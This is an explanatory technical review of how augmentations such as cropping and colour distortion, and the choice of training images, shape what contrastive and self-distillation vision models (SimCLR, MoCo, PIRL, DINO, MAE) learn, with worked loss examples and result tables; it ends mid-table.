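# How augmentations and training images shape what contrastive vision models learn

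## Contrastive learning, augmentations and two kinds of photograph

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which means it trains a neural network using a signal from the data itself, here photographs, instead of labels from human annotators. The training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting the colours. It then adjusts the network to give similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for copies of other photographs. Researchers train the network this way so that its output, a list of numbers called a representation (or features), makes later tasks easy, such as naming the object in a picture or tracing its outline.

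The network trains without labels such as "dog", so what it learns to treat as the same thing depends heavily on two decisions people make before training: how to alter the copies of each photograph, and which photographs to collect.

### One training step

SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, has few parts and makes a good first case. One step runs like this:

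1. Draw a batch of N photographs.
2. Alter each photograph twice, at random. A random alteration is an augmentation, and an altered copy is a view. The two views of one photograph form a positive pair. Views of the other photographs in the batch serve as negatives.
3. Run every view through the backbone, the main network, which turns it into a representation. Chen and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 2,048 output numbers.
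4. Run the representation through the projection head, a small network on top that shrinks it to 128 numbers.
5. Compute the loss, a number that is low when positive pairs lie close together and negatives lie far off. Nudge the weights of backbone and head to lower it.

Each positive pair has 2(N − 1) negatives, where N is the number of photographs in the batch, so a batch of 8,192 photographs gives each pair 16,382 negatives. After many passes over the dataset, the researchers discard the head and keep the backbone.

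For one positive pair the standard loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(s^{+}/\tau)}{\exp(s^{+}/\tau) + \sum_{k}\exp(s^{-}_{k}/\tau)}$$

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the two views after the head (1 if the two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles), s⁻ₖ is the similarity to the k-th negative, and τ is a setting called the temperature. This is the usual version of the formula, but *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) omits the logarithm.

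Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9, there are three negatives at 0.1 each, and the temperature is 0.2. Dividing by the temperature gives 4.5 and 0.5, whose exponentials are about 90.0 and 1.65. The fraction is then 90.0 / (90.0 + 3 × 1.65), or 0.948, and the loss is minus its natural logarithm, about 0.05, which leaves little to correct. If the similarity of one negative increases to 0.9, the fraction drops to 0.49 and the loss rises to 0.71. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) interprets the formula as a classifier that picks the one true match out of K + 1 candidates, where K is the number of negatives. In this interpretation, 0.948 is the probability the classifier gives to the right answer.

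The temperature sets how heavily the loss penalises a near miss. At τ = 1 the original similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a loss of 0.85 instead of 0.05. Chen and colleagues tried several temperatures and measured how accurately a simple classifier could then sort ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1, but 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. Yet the network trained at 0.05 was better at the matching task, finding the right partner 90.5% of the time, against 87.8% at 0.1. When they dropped the normalisation that turns a dot product into a cosine, matching accuracy rose to about 92% and classification accuracy fell to 57%.

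So a network can get better at matching while its representation gets worse. The loss rewards any cue that identifies the matching pair, including easy cues that don't require the features later tasks need. Such a cue is called a shortcut. He and colleagues found one unrelated to the content of the pictures. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using averages over the batch, seems to have leaked information between images, and the network reached a low loss without learning good features. They fixed this by shuffling the images among processors so that the two halves of a pair no longer shared the same averages.

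Training applies the loss to the head's output, but Chen and colleagues found that the layer before the head outperformed the layer after it by more than 10 percentage points, which is a reason to discard the head. Their explanation involves invariance, the property that a representation stays the same, or nearly so, when the input changes in a given way. The loss rewards the head for dropping whatever the augmentations alter, while the backbone can keep more of that information. To test this, they added random quarter-turn rotations to the training and then trained small networks to predict the rotation. These networks were right 67.6% of the time using the backbone's output, but only 25.6% using the head's output, where guessing gives 25%. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, a survey by Scardecchia (2025), connects the head to dimensional collapse, in which the different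 numbers in a representation come to repeat one another. The hope is that a representation taken from before the head avoids this collapse. Under either explanation, an argument about what the loss requires applies in full only to the head, and the backbone that people keep may be much less invariant.

### Other methods, much the same views

MoCo, from He and colleagues' paper, keeps a queue of representations from recent batches to use as negatives. A second network, whose weights slowly follow those of the first, encodes them. This provides many negatives without a huge batch. PIRL, from Misra and van der Maaten's *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019), matches a photograph to a version of itself cut into nine patches and shuffled. Its negatives come from a memory bank that stores a running average of each training image's representation.

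PIRL illustrates the benefit of invariance. Earlier work had used the same nine patches as a jigsaw puzzle, in which the network had to *predict* their order and so had to keep information about it. On the same ResNet-50 design, a simple classifier on ImageNet reached 45.7% with the puzzle and 63.6% with PIRL. Misra and van der Maaten take this as support for invariance over prediction. But their own comparison suggests that the patches account for a more modest share of the gain, because a contrastive method without the shuffled version already reached 59.0%. Most of the gain came with the contrastive approach and its training recipe, and invariance to patch order added under five points.

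Self-distillation doesn't need negatives. A student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, DINO. Both networks turn a view into a probability distribution over a fixed number of slots with no assigned meaning. The student's loss is the cross-entropy between its distribution and the teacher's for a *different* view of the same photograph. Without negatives to push photographs apart, both networks could give the same output for every photograph, a failure called collapse. DINO avoids this with two adjustments to the teacher's output. Subtracting a running average keeps any one slot from taking over but pulls the output towards a flat distribution, and sharpening the distribution balances that pull.

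DINO takes two global crops that each cover a large part of the photograph and several local crops that cover small parts. The teacher gets only the global crops, while the student gets all of them and has to produce the same output from a small crop as the teacher does from most of the picture.

This report includes self-distillation because, although it uses no negatives, it still trains the network to give the same output for two crops of one photograph, and what those crops show matters just as much. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) tested parts of DINO-style training on ImageNet. They scored the features by how often they matched corresponding points on different objects of the same kind, such as the ears of two dogs. Training with two global crops alone scored 31.2, compared with 32.0 when eight local crops were added. When they paired crops from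 two different photographs of the same ImageNet class, the score fell to 7.3. Even at a much larger scale, training still relies on crops of the same photograph. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model of nearly seven billion parameters largely on web images, using two global and eight local crops of each one.

The recipe for a view differs little from one method to the next. Purushwalkam and Gupta list the usual augmentations:

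- cropping, which cuts out a region with 20% to 100% of the image's area
- flipping the image left to right
- jittering its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue
- converting it to greyscale
- Gaussian blur

DINO adds solarisation, which inverts the brighter tones. These methods need some set of augmentations because, without them, the two views would be the same image and matching them would be trivial, as *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) points out. That paper uses a rival approach, masked image modelling, in which the network predicts hidden patches from visible ones and random masking largely takes the place of augmentation.

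### Two ways of scoring a backbone

Almost every result in this literature comes from one of two tests, and they don't always agree.

For a linear probe, researchers freeze the backbone and train only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier can only compute weighted sums of the features, so its score measures how much useful information a linear classifier can get from the existing representation. In fine-tuning, they continue training all of the backbone's weights, along with a new output layer, on labelled examples, so the score reflects both the pretraining and the new labels.

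Chen and colleagues ran both tests on SimCLR and on a network of the same design trained with ImageNet's labels. On a dataset of car models, SimCLR scored 60.0% with the linear probe and the label-trained network scored 68.8%. After fine-tuning, SimCLR was ahead, 92.1% to 91.4%. But a network trained on the car dataset from random weights reached 91.3%, so the car labels accounted for nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, and the reversal is weak evidence about the pretraining methods. *STRADAViT* (2026), a study of radio-astronomy images, also found smaller differences between starting points after fine-tuning, and therefore treats the two tests as separate measurements.

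The ranking reverses more sharply with masked image modelling. In *Masked Autoencoders*, a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) trained this way did worse on the linear probe than the same design trained with MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo. After fine-tuning it did better, at 85.9% against 84.1%. Unfreezing only the last of its 24 blocks raised its score from 73.5% to 81.0%. The paper attributes this to features that were strong but not arranged in a way a linear classifier could use. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) adds that the probe tests only the final representation, so it misses the value of well-trained lower layers as a starting point for fine-tuning.

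Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, dispute part of this. They compared 26 pretrained models and found that the methods that do relatively better after fine-tuning are mostly recent ones that use transformers. For DINO and MoCo v3, which are available with both backbones, switching from a ResNet to a transformer was enough to raise fine-tuned accuracy relative to linear-probe accuracy. The gap may therefore come more from the backbone than from the training method, though the evidence for this covers only two methods. They also found that the ImageNet linear probe predicts model rankings on eleven other datasets fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.85.

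All eleven were classification datasets, but much of the argument about views concerns dense tasks, such as detection, segmentation and depth estimation, which need an answer for each region or pixel. A classification probe can mislead badly about performance on these tasks. When Sunagad and colleagues removed DINO's local crops, probe accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.6%, while the point-matching score changed by less than one. Siméoni and colleagues found that, within single training runs, segmentation got worse after roughly 200,000 steps while ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Neither test is the correct one, so a claim that an augmentation or dataset "helps" means little unless the reader knows which test was used. In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) found that even which photographs are better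 to train on can depend on the test.

### Two kinds of photograph

Most of the experiments so far used ImageNet, whose standard training set holds about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its typical picture is object-centred: one thing dominates the frame, usually near the middle. COCO and OpenImages contain far more scene-rich images, with several objects of different kinds, such as a kitchen or a street. Van Gansbeke and colleagues give the average number of objects per image for the sets they trained on, each with about 118,000 photographs:

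| Training images | Objects per image |
|---|---|
| ImageNet (sample) | 1.7 |
| COCO | 7.3 |
| OpenImages (sample) | 8.4 |

These are averages, and some ImageNet photographs are cluttered. Large web collections fall somewhere in between. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained MoCo on nearly a billion Instagram pictures, which they describe as a mixture of single objects and whole scenes. The difference matters because the attraction of learning without labels is that any photograph should do, but people assembled ImageNet around named kinds of object.

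Two random crops of a photograph of a dog on a lawn usually both show the dog, though one may show its head and the other its back and tail. A network that learns to give these crops similar representations has learned something about dogs. But in an indoor scene shown by Purushwalkam and Gupta, one crop can land on the couch and another on the refrigerator, the dining table or the window. Because the loss has no term for what a crop contains, it treats the couch and the refrigerator as a positive pair, just like the two crops of the dog, and training makes their representations more similar.

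## Random cropping and the occlusion invariance it produces

Purushwalkam and Gupta argued in 2020 that much of the success of contrastive learning comes from matching two crops of the same object, because this teaches the network to recognise partly hidden objects. That claim has held up better than their related finding that contrastive models perform poorly when the viewpoint changes.

### The random resized crop

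The usual procedure is the random resized crop. For each view, the training program does the following:

1. It draws an area, as a share of the photograph's area, from a fixed range such as 20% to 100%.
2. It draws an aspect ratio (width divided by height), usually between 3/4 and 4/3.
3. It works out the width and height of a rectangle with that area and shape.
4. It places the rectangle at a random position inside the photograph.
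5. It cuts the rectangle out and rescales it to a fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels.

If the program draws an area of 25% and an aspect ratio of 1.25 for a photograph of 500 by 400 pixels, the crop has 50,000 pixels and measures 250 by 200. Its left edge can land anywhere in the left half of the photograph and its top edge anywhere in the upper half. Rescaling squeezes the width slightly and stretches the height. The program draws the area, aspect ratio and position again for the other view, so a dog's ear may be large in one view and tiny or missing in the other.

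The minimum crop area varies between methods. SimCLR uses 0.08, which is also the default in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. MoCo v2, an improved version of MoCo from 2020, uses 0.2, according to the settings reprinted in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021). In a square photograph, the smallest square crop has sides 28% as long as the photograph's when the minimum is 0.08, and 45% as long when it is 0.2. With the lower minimum, about one in four positive pairs includes a crop smaller than MoCo v2 allows.

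Purushwalkam and Gupta illustrate the dangers of cropping with crops that don't overlap. Such pairs are fairly rare. Two square crops of a square photograph can avoid overlapping only if their sides add up to no more than the photograph's side. Under 1% of pairs are small enough when the minimum crop area is 20% of the photograph, and about 8% are when it is 8%. Only some of those pairs are positioned so that they don't overlap. Narrower crops raise these figures somewhat, but most positive pairs still share some pixels.

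PIRL goes further by cutting nine patches from a random crop. Each patch covers at most a ninth of the photograph, and under 6% if the crop covers half of it. The network encodes each patch separately, so it has to represent a dog's ear, for example, without access to the rest of the dog, although the final representation combines all nine patches. DINO's local crops cover 5% to 40% of the photograph and its global crops 40% to 100%, according to *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023).

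### Why matching crops resembles matching hidden objects

Matching a crop of a dog's head with a crop of its back legs trains the network to treat either part as evidence of the same dog. A dog partly hidden behind a wall poses much the same problem, since the network should give the same answer as it would for the whole dog. Training on crops should therefore produce occlusion invariance, meaning that the network's output stays the same when part of an object is out of sight.

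Cropping imitates occlusion imperfectly. In a real scene, another object covers the hidden part, and that object's own features can mislead the network. A crop removes part of the image without putting anything in its place, then enlarges what remains. This also trains the network to ignore size and position, which has little to do with occlusion.

Much of the agreement between crops seems to arise in the projection head. Zhu and colleagues describe contrastive learning as a part-to-whole task, in which the backbone encodes the visible part and the projection head turns that into a representation of the whole object. To test this, they cut ImageNet pictures into small patches, picked one as a query and looked up the 24 most similar. Matches found with the backbone output of MoCo v3 mostly showed the same part, while those found with the head's output included other parts of the same kind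 of object. The head's output also worked better for retrieving whole objects cut out of COCO photographs. Average precision rose from 47.7 before the head to 55.9 after it for MoCo v3, and from 38.0 to 57.3 for DINO.

### Scoring invariance one unit at a time

To find out how much occlusion invariance remains in the backbone, Purushwalkam and Gupta adapted an older measure that examines single units, where a unit is one of the numbers in the representation. Let h_i(x) be the value of unit i for image x. The unit "fires" when

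$$s_i\,h_i(x) > t_i$$

where t_i is a threshold and s_i is either 1 or −1, so that a low value can count as a signal too. The global firing rate G(i) is the share of all test images on which the unit fires. With equally common classes, Purushwalkam and Gupta set the threshold so that this rate is one divided by the number of classes. A unit can then fire on about as many images as one class contains.

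Next they collect altered versions of the same object, such as one car at several degrees of occlusion. The local firing rate L_y(i) is the share of these versions on which the unit fires, averaged over the objects in class y. The unit's invariance for that class is the ratio

$$I_y(i) = \frac{L_y(i)}{G(i)}$$

The Top-K Representation Invariance Score averages this ratio over the K best units for each class, then over the classes. Purushwalkam and Gupta report it as a percentage of the highest possible value.

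With 10 classes, the global rate is 0.1. If a unit fires on 8 of 10 occluded versions of an object, its local rate is 0.8 and the ratio is 8. Firing on all 10 would give a ratio of 10, so this unit scores 80%. A unit that fired at random would score about 10%. When classes are equally common, the global rate cancels out and the percentage equals the local firing rate. The global rate still matters because it sets the threshold. Without a threshold, a unit could get a perfect score by firing on every image, which would make it useless for telling objects apart.

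Purushwalkam and Gupta used three datasets. For occlusion they used GOT-10K, a set of videos made for testing object trackers. Each frame has a box around the object and a label for how much of the object is hidden, on an eight-level scale. They cropped the frames to the boxes and took one picture per occlusion level from each video. For viewpoint they used ALOI, which has photographs of 1,000 objects on a turntable. PASCAL3D+ gives the viewing angle of objects in 12 categories, so they could group different objects of one category seen from the same angle, such as several chairs from the front. They call invariance within such a group instance invariance.

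These are the scores for the ten best units, in per cent:

| Network | Occlusion | Viewpoint | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ImageNet's labels | 80.9 | 89.5 | 66.1 |
| MoCo v2 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| PIRL | 84.5 | 85.8 | 53.0 |
| MoCo v2, 10% of ImageNet | 84.0 | 80.4 | 46.2 |

Both contrastive methods beat the label-trained network on occlusion but lose to it on the other two. Counting the best 25 units instead of the best ten leaves MoCo v2's lead on occlusion at just under four points but widens its deficit on viewpoint from about four points to more than seven.

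The low instance scores follow partly from the use of negatives. Contrastive training treats every photograph as its own class, so the loss falls if the representations of two different chairs move apart. Training with labels brings them together, because both photographs must be classified as "chair". Negatives can't be the whole explanation, though, since MoCo v2 and PIRL both treat each photograph as its own class and their instance scores differ by almost ten points.

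The bottom row of the table is the best evidence in the paper that occlusion invariance comes from the crops. When trained on a tenth of the photographs, MoCo v2 keeps almost all of its occlusion score but loses 16 points on instance. We would expect this if a network can learn about missing parts from crops of any modest collection of object-centred photographs, but needs to see many different chairs to learn what chairs have in common. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute PIRL's slightly higher occlusion score to its more aggressive cropping, but the bottom row gives reason to doubt this, because PIRL's lead is only 0.3 points, about as much as MoCo v2's occlusion score changes with the smaller training set.

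### How much of the difference is due to cropping

The comparison with the label-trained network is weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure selects the ten highest-scoring units, about 0.5% of a ResNet-50's 2,048, so it describes the most invariant part of the representation, whereas a linear probe can use all of it. The networks also differ in their losses and training recipes, not only in their crops.

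Training with labels normally uses random crops too. The standard PyTorch recipe for ImageNet allows crops as small as 8% of the image's area, which is smaller than MoCo v2 allows. If cropping explains the difference in occlusion scores, it must be because the contrastive loss directly compares two crops of the same photograph. A classifier only has to give each crop the right label, which it can do even when the crops produce quite different features.

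Ericsson and Gouk ran a cleaner test, changing only the augmentations. They trained three MoCo v2 networks on ImageNet, one with the standard augmentations, one with only crops and flips, and one with only colour changes and blur. They then measured the cosine similarity between the representations of each original image and its altered version, using every unit. For the crop test, they compared 1,000 photographs with random crops of them. For the viewpoint test, they compared pictures of the same ALOI object from different angles.

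| Network | Random crops | ALOI viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, standard augmentations | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| MoCo v2, crops and flips only | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| MoCo v2, colour and blur only | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Trained with labels | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Random weights | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Without crops in training, MoCo v2 handles crops no better than an untrained network. This shows that training on crops causes the invariance to crops, but it doesn't show whether it also causes invariance to other objects blocking the view. Standard MoCo v2 and the label-trained network score almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.18, and the label-trained network is slightly ahead when invariance is measured by the distance between representations. The contrastive advantage that Purushwalkam and Gupta found in the best units hardly shows up in the representation as a whole.

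The viewpoint column contradicts their results more directly. On the same dataset, standard MoCo v2 now scores well above the label-trained network, 0.77 to 0.64. But the two measures differ. Cosine similarity goes up whenever the representation changes little as the object turns, even if other objects have similar representations. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) gives an extreme example, an untrained network that appears invariant because it represents all objects in nearly the same way. Ericsson and Gouk reduce this problem by subtracting the average representation first. The firing threshold addresses it by limiting how many images a unit can fire on. So a contrastive representation may well change less when an object turns, while its best units for a particular object are less reliable.

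In *On the robustness of self-supervised representations for multi-view object classification*, Torpey and Klein (2022) used a test that requires representations to be both stable and distinct. For a photograph of an object, they found the most similar labelled photograph taken from another angle and checked whether it showed the same object or class. Eight networks trained on matching views, including MoCo v2, SimCLR and DINO, averaged 95.7% on ALOI, compared with 93.6% for four networks trained on labels. On a set of cars, the figures were 92.7% and 89.3%, and the gap grew when the angles were more than 150 degrees apart. The label-trained networks scored higher on a small collection of 3D reconstruction photographs, with 90.7% compared with 88.3%.

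Torpey and Klein attribute the discrepancy with the 2020 scores to the different measure, the different models and ALOI's pictures looking unlike ImageNet's. The last explanation fails because their own self-supervised networks came out ahead on ALOI. The different measure is a more convincing explanation, since Ericsson and Gouk's results also reversed with MoCo v2 itself. Together, these results make it hard to argue that contrastive training has a general weakness with viewpoint.

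Invariance to crops can also hurt performance on tasks that depend on an object's position and size, such as locating the corner of an eye. Ericsson and Gouk trained linear models to find facial landmarks from each network's features. These models explained 0.68 of the variation for the network trained without crops or flips, 0.47 for the standard network and 0.17 for the network trained on crops and flips alone. The standard network was better at naming objects in the Caltech101 dataset, with 87% accuracy compared with 57% for the network trained without crops or flips.

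### Hiding patches instead of cropping

Masked image modelling hides most of the picture outright, so it would be odd if it taught nothing about occlusion. Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, go further and argue that it is a kind of contrastive learning in disguise. Their main example is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, in which an encoder f processes the visible patches and a decoder d predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss, computed on the hidden patches, is

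$$\left\| d(f(x_{\text{visible}})) - x_{\text{hidden}} \right\|^2$$

Now suppose the encoder preserves enough information for another decoder, d′, to rebuild the hidden patches from their own encoding. Then d′(f(x_hidden)) is approximately x_hidden, and substituting it gives

$$\left\| d(f(x_{\text{visible}})) - d'(f(x_{\text{hidden}})) \right\|^2$$

The loss now compares the encodings of two complementary parts of one image, much as SimCLR compares two crops. Kong and Zhang treat a crop as a mask that hides everything outside a rectangle.

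The argument's weak point is that the comparison takes place after the decoders. The two encodings don't have to be similar, as long as the decoders can turn them into similar pixels. This requirement is looser than the one contrastive learning places on its projection head, so the algebra alone doesn't prove that the encoder's features are invariant.

Kong and Zhang measured occlusion invariance by comparing features from complete images with features from the same images after removing 10% to 90% of the patches. The features stayed similar in MAE but diverged in MoCo v3 and a label-trained network, particularly when most of the image was missing. The comparison favored MAE, because it trains on images with 75% of their patches missing and the other networks had never seen such images. Kong and Zhang also replaced MAE's pixel loss with a contrastive one. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy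 barely changed, at 82.9% against 83.1%. They conclude that the masking matters and the choice of loss doesn't. On a linear probe, however, the contrastive loss lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 41.1%, and accuracy recovered only when they changed how the encoder handles the missing patches.

Kong and Zhang pretrained MAE on a single photograph for five epochs and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet with labels. It reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for a network trained from random weights for the same 100 epochs of labelled training. Using 1,000 photographs gave no further improvement. MoCo v3 pretrained on 1,000 photographs reached only 79.2%, which is worse than no pretraining. Kong and Zhang suggest that MAE learns to cope with missing patches in a way that hardly depends on what the pictures show. This is consistent with MoCo v2 keeping its occlusion score when trained on a tenth of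 ImageNet, although MoCo evidently needs more than 1,000 images. But MAE's better fine-tuned score doesn't show that occlusion invariance is the cause, because pretraining on one photograph might just give the weights a more useful starting scale or structure.

### Viewpoint and occlusion in DINOv2 and DINOv3

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested how well features carry over when the camera moves. Their models included DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3, which train on far larger image collections. They stored patch features and labels from photographs taken at some angles, then labelled each patch of a new photograph using its 30 nearest neighbours in the store. The score is the average intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided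 by their combined area. The easy version of the test stored photographs from four angles across a 90-degree range, and the extreme version stored photographs from one angle.

| Model | Easy | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 each lose under 5% of their score, and the original DINO loses about 12%. All the models lose the most over the first small changes of angle. Lilova and colleagues suspect that matching different augmentations of an image helps, but the original DINO is trained that way too, so the larger datasets or other changes in training must explain some of its successors' greater stability.

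Averages like these can hide differences between camera angles and between kinds of rotation. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) measures how fast features change when the camera moves slightly, and notes that some instability is unavoidable at angles that happen to conceal an object's shape. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), rotating the image in its plane changed DINOv2's overall representation more than that of any other encoder tested. DINOv2's augmentations include flips but no rotations, so it isn't trained to represent a tilted image the same way as an upright one.

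Stable features can still contain information about which way an object faces. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on vision models' features to decide whether two pictures showed the same object rotated or its mirror image, which requires information about pose. This information was strongest in the middle layers and mostly faded towards the final ones, though less so in DINOv3. The label-trained network did poorly, and MAE failed at every layer.

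In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested 31 pretrained models and reached a different conclusion about MAE. They checked whether the most similar pictures of an object also showed it in a similar pose. On computer-generated pictures, most models again did best around the middle of the network, but MAE's final layer scored 0.925 out of 1, close to DINOv2's 0.932 and above DINOv3's 0.912. The conflict may come from how the two studies compared pictures. Mason and colleagues averaged all the patches of a picture into one list of numbers, which discards much of the layout, while Yeasmin and colleagues compared the pictures patch by patch.

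PoseBench also includes real photographs of objects partly hidden by other things. As less of the object remained visible, DINOv2's scores fell least, while those of the label-trained vision transformer and BEiT fell most. BEiT is a masked image model that predicts codes for the hidden patches instead of pixels. The label-trained network's poor result agrees with what Purushwalkam and Gupta found in 2020, but BEiT's fits poorly with the account given by Kong and Zhang, who tested masked image modelling only on MAE. DINOv2's training both matches crops and predicts the features of masked patches, so its result doesn't show which of the two helps more.

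## Colour and other appearance changes

Cropping changes which part of an object is visible but leaves the colours almost the same. Two crops of a dog on a lawn both contain a lot of green and some brown in similar shades, even when one shows the head and the other the tail. A network can pair them by colour without recognising a dog. Methods such as SimCLR recolour each view at random to block this shortcut, but this also trains the network to ignore colour, which some tasks need.

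### Matching crops by their colours

A colour histogram counts an image's pixels at each intensity level. Chen and colleagues compared histograms for different crops of two photographs and found that the histograms alone were enough to identify which photograph a crop came from. They addressed this with random colour distortion, which combines colour jitter with occasional conversion to greyscale.

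"A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations" (2020) tested pairs of augmentations by training SimCLR with each pair. The experiment resized each photograph to a standard size, then altered only one of its two copies. Altering only one copy lowers all the scores, so only the differences between them matter. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet when the altered copy got a random crop followed by one other change.

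| Change after the crop | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 30.2 |
| Cutout (blanking a patch) | 33.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 35.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 39.9 |
| Sobel filter (keeps only edges) | 46.0 |
| Colour distortion | 56.3 |

Colour distortion without the crop reached only 18.8%, so neither change works well alone. The rest of the table also fits the histogram explanation. Rotation, cutout and blur leave the overall colours mostly unchanged, and none adds as much as two points. The Sobel filter removes colour from one copy and adds 13 points, although it also discards most of the picture.

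With both copies altered, accuracy rose from 59.6% at an eighth of the usual distortion strength to 63.2% at full strength. Over the same range, the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Matching colours doesn't help a classifier that has to name the object, so distorting them blocks no shortcut and only removes information. Researchers have since trained DINOv2 without colour changes on far more photographs, so the size of SimCLR's gain may not carry over to larger models.

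### What the network loses

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that a network trained to ignore colour may struggle to tell a red car from a yellow one, or one bird species from another. They built a version of MoCo, called LooC, that trains some of its outputs to keep what the augmentations alter. With colour and rotation as the two augmentations, it makes four views of each photograph:

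1. a query view, with a random rotation and random colours
2. a view with a new rotation and new colours
3. a view with the query's rotation and new colours
4. a view with the query's colours and a new rotation

Three projection heads share one backbone. The first head matches the query with view 2, as in ordinary contrastive learning, and so becomes invariant to both changes. The second matches the query with view 3 and treats views 2 and 4 as negatives, although they show the same photograph. It can tell them apart only by their rotation, so it has to keep that information. The third does the same for colour, with view 4 as the match. For a head i that keeps one kind of information, the loss is

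$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(s^{-}_{ik}/\tau)}$$

where s_ii is the similarity between the query and its match, s_ij covers all the other views of the same photograph as well as the match, and s⁻_ik covers other photographs. The backbone has to serve all three heads, so it can't discard colour or rotation.

Xiao and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and then tested two linear probes, one for classifying the object and one for identifying which of four orientations the image was in.

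| Network | Rotation (%) | Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation added | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| LooC with rotation added | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation as an augmentation lowered MoCo's accuracy on the rotation task by almost 18 points, so the projection head doesn't fully keep the backbone from learning unwanted invariance. LooC avoided this drop. When the researchers rotated both of MoCo's views by the same angle, which removes any reward for ignoring rotation, accuracy on the rotation task rose only to 45.5%, so part of the drop may come from training on images in every orientation rather than from matching views that differ in orientation.

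The larger variant, LooC++, outputs the features from all its heads, so Xiao and colleagues could test what each head contributed. They trained one network with colour, rotation and texture changes, then trained linear classifiers on different combinations of its features. They tested the classifiers on the 1,010 species in iNaturalist 2019 and on pictures corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage.

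| Features | Objects (%) | Species (%) | Corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to all three | 78.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| Plus colour | 79.7 | 42.9 | 47.1 |
| Plus rotation | 81.5 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| Plus texture | 80.3 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| All | 82.2 | 45.9 | 48.0 |

Colour features add 4.4 points for species but only 1.2 for objects, while rotation features add about three for both. Any extra features give a classifier more information, but that can't explain this difference. Texture features help with clean pictures but hurt with corrupted ones, probably because the classifier comes to rely on fine detail that noise and blur destroy.

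On species, LooC++ scored 45.9% and ordinary MoCo 36.2%, but only 2.5 points of that gain came from using separate heads for colour, rotation and texture. MoCo reached 43.4% when Xiao and colleagues gave it the same three augmentations and several heads, all trained in the usual way.

Zhang and Ma (2022) object in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* that LooC still treats all augmentations alike within the backbone. They divide a ResNet into four stages and apply a contrastive loss after each one. The views for the first stage differ by a crop and one other augmentation, and each later stage adds one more, so the last augmentation directly affects only the deepest layers. They got the best results by introducing the most important augmentations first.

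The last stage still has to match views that differ in every way, and most later tasks use its output. To address this, Zhang and Ma also give the projection head the settings used to alter each view, such as the amounts by which brightness and hue changed. The head can then account for the recolouring, so matching the views depends less on the backbone discarding colour. They report improvements over several baseline methods in classification, detection and segmentation.

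### When one easy feature crowds out the others

Colour is one case of a broader problem called feature suppression. Two views usually share several features that could identify the photograph, and a network may learn the easiest and neglect the rest. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied this by adding easily learned features to images.

In one experiment, Chen, Luo and Li added a handwritten MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph, repeated in nine fixed places, before making the views. When they used only a few different digit images, thousands of photographs shared the same one, so it hardly helped to match views of the same photograph. As they increased the number of digit images, SimCLR's features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising the ImageNet objects. A network trained with ImageNet labels was almost unaffected.

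In another experiment, the researchers placed two digits on a blank canvas, keeping one at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarging the other. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify the small digit from the learned features.

| Small-digit accuracy (%) | Other digit 20 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
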